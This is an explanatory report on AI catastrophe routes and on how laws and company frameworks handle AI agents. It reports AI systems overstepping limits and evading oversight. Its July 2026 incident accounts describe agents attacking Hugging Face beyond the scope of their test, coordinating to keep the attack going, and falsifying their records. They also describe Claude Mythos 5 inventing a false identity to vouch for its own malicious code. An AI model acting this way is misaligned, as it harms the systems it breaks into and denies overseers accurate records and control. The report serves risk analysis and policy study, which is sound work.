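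AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve just one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would reduce the total from $100 million to $55 million, and even making it free would leave $50 million. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could help with the other process. Shortages of data or of computers for experiments could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

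Some omitted factors could instead speed up progress. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computers and data, so the complete loop may be stronger than the research loop alone. A new discovery could also open up easier improvements just as the old ones run out.

The formula leaves out which abilities improve. AI might become much better at tasks with quick, clear results, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at running a hospital or a political campaign. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. It could still be dangerous, because breaking into computers also gives quick, clear results. It would also give less reason to expect, as Christiano does, that large economic changes will come first.

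This also leaves out time. Even if the total gain has no limit, it builds up over many rounds, each of which may require months of training and testing. In Burtsev's model, extra computers and researchers can't multiply an improvement by more than R in each development cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain would grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. This is very fast, but much slower than the overnight transformation that "explosion" suggests.

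Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. One reason is that even a gradual increase in pace can make a safeguard useless. Suppose a government institute needs three months to test a model, and a company replaces its model every six months. The institute's findings arrive three months before the replacement. If the interval shrinks to three months, they arrive on the day of the replacement. If it shrinks to two, they arrive a month after it, however good the tests are.

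## Can AI without agency cause a catastrophe?

AI could contribute to a catastrophe in at least three ways without choosing any goals of its own. A model could help someone who wants to kill many people. Many smaller harms from AI could weaken a society until it collapses. Or people could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they lose their influence over governments and markets. Governments that concentrate on agents and leave chatbots to ordinary consumer law could miss these risks.

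| Route | Who selects the target | What the AI has to do | Where people could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to a malicious person | The person | Give accurate advice | Refuse the request or restrict access |
| Accumulated damage | Many people and companies, each choosing something small | Cause or assist many limited harms | Track how harms in different sectors combine |
| Gradual loss of influence | Nobody | Do the work better or more cheaply than people | Protect people's income and political power |

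### Help to a malicious person

Someone planning an attack can supply the goal, the target and the determination, and use a model only for its knowledge. The model then needs to meet only the first of Carlsmith's three conditions (advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness). Relying on a model without agency limits the attacker, because one person can direct only so many projects at once, and every question gives the developer a chance to notice and refuse. But the danger could arrive sooner, because the AI has to meet fewer conditions.

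Biological weapons are a particular worry because a disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Language models do well on written biology tests, but making a virus also takes manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier benchmarks tested a model with a single question, which reveals little about how a beginner would manage over weeks of work.

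*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to work alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone could use the internet, but only about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The core sequence of tasks was to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

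Only 4 of the 77 people with access to language models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

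Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. Of the participants with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the model users who succeeded did so about six days sooner. A larger share of model users than of the others reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

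The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from a description.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, especially since models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

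### What developers found in their 2026 models

The benefit may be much larger on work that needs only a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The review also suggests that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows.

Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly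 uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reaches the same two conclusions about the newer model. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert significant time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. In a separate exercise, biologists with PhDs designed a defence against an engineered crop disease, working with specialists in using language models. Graders couldn't reliably tell the teams that included plant-disease specialists from those that didn't. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model added, but seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without it.

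The model still made errors in scale and presented guesses about yield and dose as reliable figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others used them in later steps. This fits what happened to the beginners in Hong's trial and suggests that trained scientists working outside their speciality may gain the most.

In Anthropic's tests, experts mostly judged plans, while the trial measured what people could do with their hands. It therefore doesn't follow from the 5.2% figure that a 2026 model is safe, or from Anthropic's ratings that a beginner with one would now succeed. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's assessment concentrates on whether the model could replace or speed up experts, because Anthropic already treats the model as able to help with known weapons.

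Anthropic has acted without waiting for better evidence. It launched Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, with filters that blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. These filters would be just as necessary for a model that could never act by itself.

### Damage that accumulates

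In the second route, the harms come from many sources and nobody plans their combined effect. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly overwhelms humanity, from an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems a society depends on, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

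Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals hack connected appliances to steal people's identities. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

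Many different people choose the targets along the way. A campaign chooses which voters to mislead and a thief chooses whose identity to steal, but neither is trying to bring down civilisation. However, Kasirzadeh describes the final shock, a cyberattack on power grids, as orchestrated, so someone or something must have chosen that target. The scenario is therefore not a pure example of catastrophe without agency. But Kasirzadeh's general account requires only a triggering event, and in a sufficiently fragile society a severe storm or a faulty software update might be enough.

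Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a similar argument while explicitly assuming that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. In his model, AI causes several kinds of harm, which make one another worse and together are large enough to be a catastrophe. Some of these harms come from deliberate misuse or accidents. Others, such as widespread unemployment, would result from the combined actions of many people and organisations.

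A hospital's power supply shows how harms can multiply. Suppose the mains fails on one day in 1,000, and the backup generator fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the hospital loses all power on about one day in 100,000, or once in 274 years. If cyberattacks then make mains failures ten times as common, and a shortage of technicians makes the generator ten times as likely to fail, the hospital loses all power 100 times as often, or about once every three years.

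One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports the claim that a shock can spread quickly, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered from the pandemic's economic disruption.

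Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity realistic and calls for simulations and monitoring that could detect approaching thresholds. Until those exist, the theory describes how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is. Bales argues only that the possibility deserves study, and he deliberately leaves out benefits such as better cyber defence, which might prevent some of the harms from accumulating.

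### A gradual loss of influence

The third route is gradual and needs no malicious person. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and boycotts also influence institutions, but Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this everyday dependence matters because nobody has seen a society without it.

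In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in those jobs will lose business to companies that don't. Wages will shrink as a share of national income, and producers will have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies will also have less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs.

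People might try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on lobbying and persuasion, which makes protective laws harder to pass. Kulveit and colleagues think the process is so hard to stop because of this interaction. In a milder version, people remain comfortable but have little say over what the economy produces. In a more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

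In this story, no manager, voter or AI system aims for the eventual result. A manager who replaces a payroll department with software, for example, is trying to cut costs. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the result could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking". They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent it, since every system in the story could already be doing that.

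*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) describes a scenario in which people gradually use language models to automate the economy until they can no longer remove the automation without severe suffering. Baum traced this scenario to earlier work by Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch. He judged that the language models of that time fell well short of what a takeover might need.

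*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both assume that technology will keep advancing without interruption. The objection is more serious for Kasirzadeh, because blackouts, economic crashes and wars would also damage the data centres and supply chains that AI depends on. Kulveit's scenario is compatible with a booming economy, but it requires AI to become a good substitute for most human work and people not to redistribute the gains or reverse course while they still can.

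This scenario also requires more agency than the phrase describing it might suggest. AI systems that run departments and make investments would have to pursue assigned goals over long periods and choose many intermediate targets, as the hospital's agent did at level 3. They would not need a final goal of their own or any wish for power. A catastrophe is therefore possible without agency in this stronger sense, but it can still depend on systems that act.

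### Tools that only give advice

Because agents bring dangers of their own, several researchers have asked whether people could have very capable AI without them. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case that this was possible in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about superintelligent agents. He contrasted agents with what he called "tool AI".

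Agents and tools both work out which action would best achieve some result. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds a route but leaves the driving to the user. He thought developers would naturally build tools first, and people could use them to study the dangers of agents.

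The writer Gwern Branwen replied in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would favour agents because they would be both faster and more intelligent. He argued that if a person has to approve every step, the person becomes the slowest part of the system, so a company that trades shares or defends a network gains by letting the AI act. He also argued that a system that chooses its own experiments, data and use of computing time can learn more than one that waits for people to supply them.

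The history of language models supports parts of both views. Millions of people adopted chatbots as useful tools before agents worked well. But in March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, a programmer published Auto-GPT, a fairly simple program that turned the model into an agent by running it in a loop towards a goal.

### AI as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another alternative in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could eventually perform nearly every task without any single system that pursues goals across all of them, an arrangement he called "Comprehensive AI Services". One service might design a bridge, another check the design and a third order the steel. Each would have a limited budget and stop once it delivered its result.

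Drexler applied the same idea to AI research. Services could automate designing, training and testing new services, so AI could improve very quickly without a system that rewrites itself. He accepted that some services would be agents, as long as their tasks had clear limits. People would still decide which services to build and how to combine them.

Developers have since moved partly away from Drexler's proposal. He expected many specialised systems, but a single language model can write code, translate and give legal advice. Companies usually run that model as many separate jobs, though, which is closer to what he proposed.

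The attack on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in relying on limited jobs to keep AI safe. Each agent had only one test to complete, but by sharing messages, the agents kept the attack going after many of them had stopped. So people can't judge the safety of a collection of services by checking each one alone. They also have to control what the services can pass to one another.

### How Scientist AI would work

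In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without trying to change anything. It would have no tools for acting and no preference about what happens after it answers.

An ordinary language model learns to imitate text written by people, who have goals and sometimes lie. Scientist AI would instead treat text as evidence to explain. If a company claims on its website that its product is harmless, the system would consider both that the claim may be true and that the company may want to sell more.

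The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and weights each one by how plausible it is. An inference system then answers questions by combining what the theories predict:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose someone asks whether mixing two cleaning products will release a dangerous gas. A theory with 70% of the weight gives no chance of this, and another with 30% gives a 10% chance. The combined probability is 0.3 × 10%, or 3%. A system that relied only on the most heavily weighted theory would rate the mixture as safe. No computer could list every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the calculation.

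"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" proposes using Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail for other AI. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. In the July attack, many agents recognised that breaking into Hugging Face was out of scope but continued anyway. A separate system that was not trying to succeed at the test might have stopped them.

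Even an accurate guardrail would need a very low limit on the chance of harm it allows. If it allowed any action with up to a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that took 1,000 actions at that limit would have nearly a 10% chance of causing serious harm at least once. An agent that searches through thousands of possible actions may also find the few that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe.

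The 2025 paper set out a research plan rather than a finished system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors to pursue the plan. LawZero intended to demonstrate the method on openly available models before seeking money to train one as large as the leading commercial systems. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that this research had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. His optimism is weak evidence because he founded the organisation. The harder test is whether such a system can match an ordinary model's abilities while keeping its probabilities accurate on unfamiliar questions.

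### Putting the predictor in a loop

Suppose LawZero succeeds in building its predictor, and someone wants to use it to make as much money as possible. A short program has the predictor list 20 possible actions and estimate how much each would earn. The program carries out the best one, adds the result to the data and repeats the process. The predictor still has no goals, but the program and the predictor together pursue money and adjust when a plan fails. Developers turn language models into agents in the same way.

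The combined system could be dangerous for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave. The program compares options only by expected earnings, so it will stay online or deceive a customer if doing so raises them. Its owner could add a question about harm and block the risky actions, but a criminal could leave that question out.

Access controls would make the loop harder to build. The developer could keep the weights on its own computers, limit how many questions a user can ask, and refuse questions that look like steps in a harmful plan. These measures resemble the filters Anthropic uses for biology, and they would fail if someone stole the weights. Gwern's economic argument also applies to honest users, who would save time by letting a program act on the answers. Some researchers have therefore proposed legal restrictions on agents as well.

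The design still has a use despite the objection. An agent built from a language model may have goals or habits from its training that nobody knows about, whereas an agent built with this design would have its goal written in a program that people can read. A developer could inspect that goal before running the agent, provided that the predictor had no goals of its own.

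## How do current rules treat agents?

Few current rules are written for agents. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States treat an agent like any other AI system or model. If a company built an agent around Bengio's predictor, its duties would depend on other factors, such as how much computation went into training the model, what purpose the company sold the agent for, or how large the company was.

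| Rules | What triggers a duty | Legally binding? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The use the provider intends | Yes | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Contact with people, or generated content | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Training computation, or a decision by the European Commission | Yes | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
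| California's frontier AI law | Training computation and company revenue | Yes | January 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Deploying an agent | No | January 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Measured capability | No | First use of its top cyber level in September 2026 |

Only Singapore's framework applies to a system because it is an agent, and following it is voluntary.

### Autonomy in the EU's definition

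The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It covers any "AI system". Article 3(1) defines this as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Those outputs must be able to influence physical or virtual surroundings.

Because of the word "varying", the definition covers systems with very little autonomy as well as systems with a great deal, but it doesn't attach heavier duties to the more autonomous ones. A chatbot that drafts one email for a person to check and an agent that sends a thousand by itself both meet the definition, which doesn't distinguish between them.

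The European Commission thinks the AI Act's existing rules are enough for agents for now. Its guidance page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, explains that agents are not a separate category and that "AI agent" has no legal definition. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for models apply. It usually also has an interface, which makes the whole thing an AI system, so the rules for systems apply too. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and its AI Office has invited bids for technical work that includes testing how safe and secure agents are.

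This approach avoids court arguments about whether a product is an agent, a word with many rival definitions. But a regulator that wants to act must find grounds in rules that mostly concern something else.

### Duties that depend on intended use

The Act puts its heaviest duties for systems on those it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into this class if it is a product, or a safety part of a product, that already needs an independent inspection, such as a medical device. It can also do so if its provider intends it for a listed use in an area such as critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement.

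Autonomy hardly affects whether a system counts as high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants for a manager could be high-risk even though it never acts on its own, while an agent that books and pays for tennis courts probably isn't.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it hard for companies that sell general agents to avoid the high-risk classification. "Intended purpose" means the use a provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a company presents its agent as good for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose. Ruling them out in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the agent choosing whom to interview.

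Customers can also take on a provider's duties. Suppose a hospital buys an agent that its maker sells only for testing computer security, then uses it to choose which nurses to interview. By changing the agent's purpose, the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system under the law.

A company also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a sensitive job among several small agents. According to *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a decision-making system and the agents that supply it with data count as a single AI system. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reads the draft the same way and adds that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Putting a person in charge of the agent is therefore part of complying with the rules and does not exempt the company from them.

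Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must set up risk management, make sure the system keeps logs, check the quality of its data and arrange for human oversight, according to the European Commission's general guidance. Several of these duties would suit agents well. But the guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, and the EU has postponed the duties. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, moved the rules for listed uses from August 2026, and those for products from August 2027, to the dates in the table.

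An agent's intended purpose is also a weak guide to what it may do to reach its goal. An agent sold for testing a company's own servers may fall outside the list of high-risk uses. The attack on Hugging Face also began with a security test, and the danger came from the systems the agents entered to pass it.

### When an agent meets a person

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act apply when a system deals directly with people. The provider must design the system so that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the Act also began.

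The Commission's guidance on Article 50 covers agents in more detail than the Act does. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) reports that agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever interaction is reasonably likely. Calling the agent an "assistant" or putting a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

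This rule addresses part of what went wrong in AISI's test in July, when Claude Mythos 5 used a second false identity to vouch for its own malicious code. A maintainer who knew that both contributors were the same AI system would have had good reason to be suspicious. But an agent that invents an identity is already departing from its design, so disclosure works only as well as the developer's other efforts to make the agent behave. The rule also doesn't protect the owner of a server that an agent enters without interacting with anyone.

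The status of the guidance is also uncertain. The European Commission approved its content on 20 July, but *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) states that it applies only after formal adoption, which had to wait for translation into every EU language. Article 50 binds companies in the meantime.

A few duties apply regardless of a system's purpose. The Act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and the Commission expects agent developers to build in safeguards against this.

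### Computation, autonomy and systemic risk

The Act's first test for models is the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That is about 500 times the training computation at which GPT-3 models could first do short sums.

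Measuring a model by its training compute has the advantage that the company knows the total before release, but the total doesn't include what a harness adds afterwards. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it only as a chatbot. Another trains one with 8 × 10²⁴ and sells it as an agent with a browser, a bank account and access to its customers' servers. The presumption covers only the chatbot's model.

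The European Commission can correct this by designating a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This is the clearest place in the Act where acting more like an agent can bring a model more duties, but the Commission has to decide this for each model. It can also change the threshold or add others.

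Once a model has this status, its provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it implements are binding.

The Code names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed as possible sources. Several other passages concern a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents.

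Current rules require a provider to assess whether people could lose control of a model, which can depend on the model's abilities, its tendencies and the tools people give it. Nobody has to decide whether the model is AGI or whether its goals are its own. The main weakness is that providers make most of these assessments themselves.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The announcement by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The framework extends a general AI framework from 2020. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records a revision on 20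 May.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: an organisation should assess and limit the risks in advance, make particular people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The head of security who wants to test a hospital's defences might apply the framework by giving the agent access to only the hospital's network, naming the person who approves each new kind of target, installing a way to stop the agent, and teaching her staff what it can get wrong.

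The first of these steps matters for an agent that selects its own targets, because it limits what the agent can reach before anyone knows which targets it will choose. That makes the framework more relevant to agents than a threshold for training computation. But Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that compliance is voluntary. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as they would be without the framework. The framework also addresses organisations that deploy agents, so it offers less guidance to developers who are still training them.

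The United States is at an earlier stage and has started with technical standards. On 17 February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, launched a programme for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April, and promised guidelines later.

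The announcement creates no duties, and much of it is about helping businesses adopt agents with confidence. The work on identity could still improve safety. If servers could check which agent was asking for access and who had authorised it, login details like those the July agents found would be less useful on their own.

### State laws in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced AI models, and the binding rules come from the states. In September, the leading developers signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety audits, but it is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

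*United States*, Tam's overview from November 2026, gives the main dates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit by an independent body from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

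California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company could sell a dangerous agent without having those duties if someone else had trained the model.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties fall on companies that develop large models, whether the models are used in chatbots or agents. A published framework may well cover autonomous behaviour, but the developer chooses most of the commitments in it. Illinois's audits will test whether companies comply, which is somewhat better than relying on the companies' own assurances.

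### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Developers' own frameworks use measured capability, and the leading example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, includes autonomy in the measurement. It has two levels for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model reaches "High" if it can either write working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with complex and stealthy intrusions. Because assisting is enough, a model that only answers an expert's questions could qualify.

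A model can reach OpenAI's higher "Critical" level in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". The second condition resembles level 3 of the hospital example, where a person supplies an outcome and the agent works out the rest.

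So the difference between High and Critical is partly whether a model helps people or acts alone. No binding rule in the table makes this distinction. OpenAI makes it for computer security, where an agent's independence changes how many attacks are possible and who needs the skill to carry them out.

OpenAI used benchmarks and tests by experts to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to attack known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the experts' tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

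OpenAI's own rules require it to add safeguards during development, as well as before release, when a model reaches Critical. These safeguards must cover both misuse by people and harmful actions the model takes that nobody requested. On misuse, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 would still get through, and the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be 59%. This is why OpenAI also adds filters and monitors accounts it considers risky.

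For the second, OpenAI set traps modelled on the July attack, using the hardest tasks from ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulated internet, Astra completed unrequested attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

One likely reason is that OpenAI had just trained Astra to respect the kind of limits its own test checks, while AISI's simulation presented a different temptation. Whatever the reason, someone who saw only OpenAI's result would think much better of Astra than someone who saw only AISI's. A company that sets the threshold, picks the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough can reach a favourable answer without being dishonest.

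Under its framework, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities, and warned users that monitoring might interrupt legitimate work. But no regulator had required OpenAI to call the model Critical, and OpenAI did not need a regulator to agree that its safeguards were sufficient.

### Which duties apply before release?

The incidents of 2026 happened while companies and a government institute were testing models, and most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. Most duties under the EU AI Act would have applied too late. The Act regulates general-purpose models placed on the EU market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before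 placing them on the market.

The exclusion makes sense for a laboratory experiment that affects nobody outside the laboratory. But it is based on the assumption that a model stays there until someone sells it, and the July agents got out. Once a model is on the market, its provider must also assess systemic risks that stem from its development. That could improve the provider's next training run, but it does little for a company that the model attacked months earlier.

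A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The same attack therefore involved one model inside the Act's scope and another probably outside it, and agents running on both did the same things on the same message board.

California's law applies at an earlier stage, requiring large developers to address catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets round their oversight. For risks of this kind, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, covers models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The July agents' attempts to get round the check they expected look like such a case. But a duty to assess and report a risk does not require a developer to stop a test.

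When it published the governance framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its separate Preparedness Framework also contains internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company can choose to end those practices.

Companies had promised to look for danger during training well before any of these laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers typically plan to evaluate models during training as well as before and after deployment. But a threshold based on measured capability also has a timing problem, because a test can find an ability only after the model has it. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It confirmed the level on 1 September. For some time before August, nobody knew that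 the strictest safeguards might be needed.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, by which time it had put new security requirements in place.

On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The guidelines refer to safety cases, an idea from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For a training run, the argument might be that the agents can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if they did, and that staff could stop them in time.

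Requiring a safety case before each large training run would close much of the gap before release. OpenAI's September guidelines do not go that far. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also do not cover a company's internal use of a model after training.

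Their practical recommendations respond closely to what happened in July. Developers should attack their own isolation measures to find gaps, connect monitoring to an alarm that pauses a run automatically, and stop rewarding models that cheat. Because some of the July agents falsified their own records, developers should also store transcripts in a form nobody can alter, which would protect the evidence an investigation depends on.

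By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should be isolated from. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

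That is a real change from checks at release. But the bodies OpenAI names as having to be convinced all belong to OpenAI or its foundation, whereas in aviation an airline can't approve its own aircraft design.

OpenAI has also asked for outside rules. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called on Congress to set mandatory national requirements based on capability. The company's proposal for international standards is more cautious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that those standards would not automatically require licences or reviews before release.

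On 30 November OpenAI went a step earlier, to the decision to build a model at all. As Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports, it proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of the measures it suggested for setting common thresholds is perplexity, which comes from how well a model predicts text:

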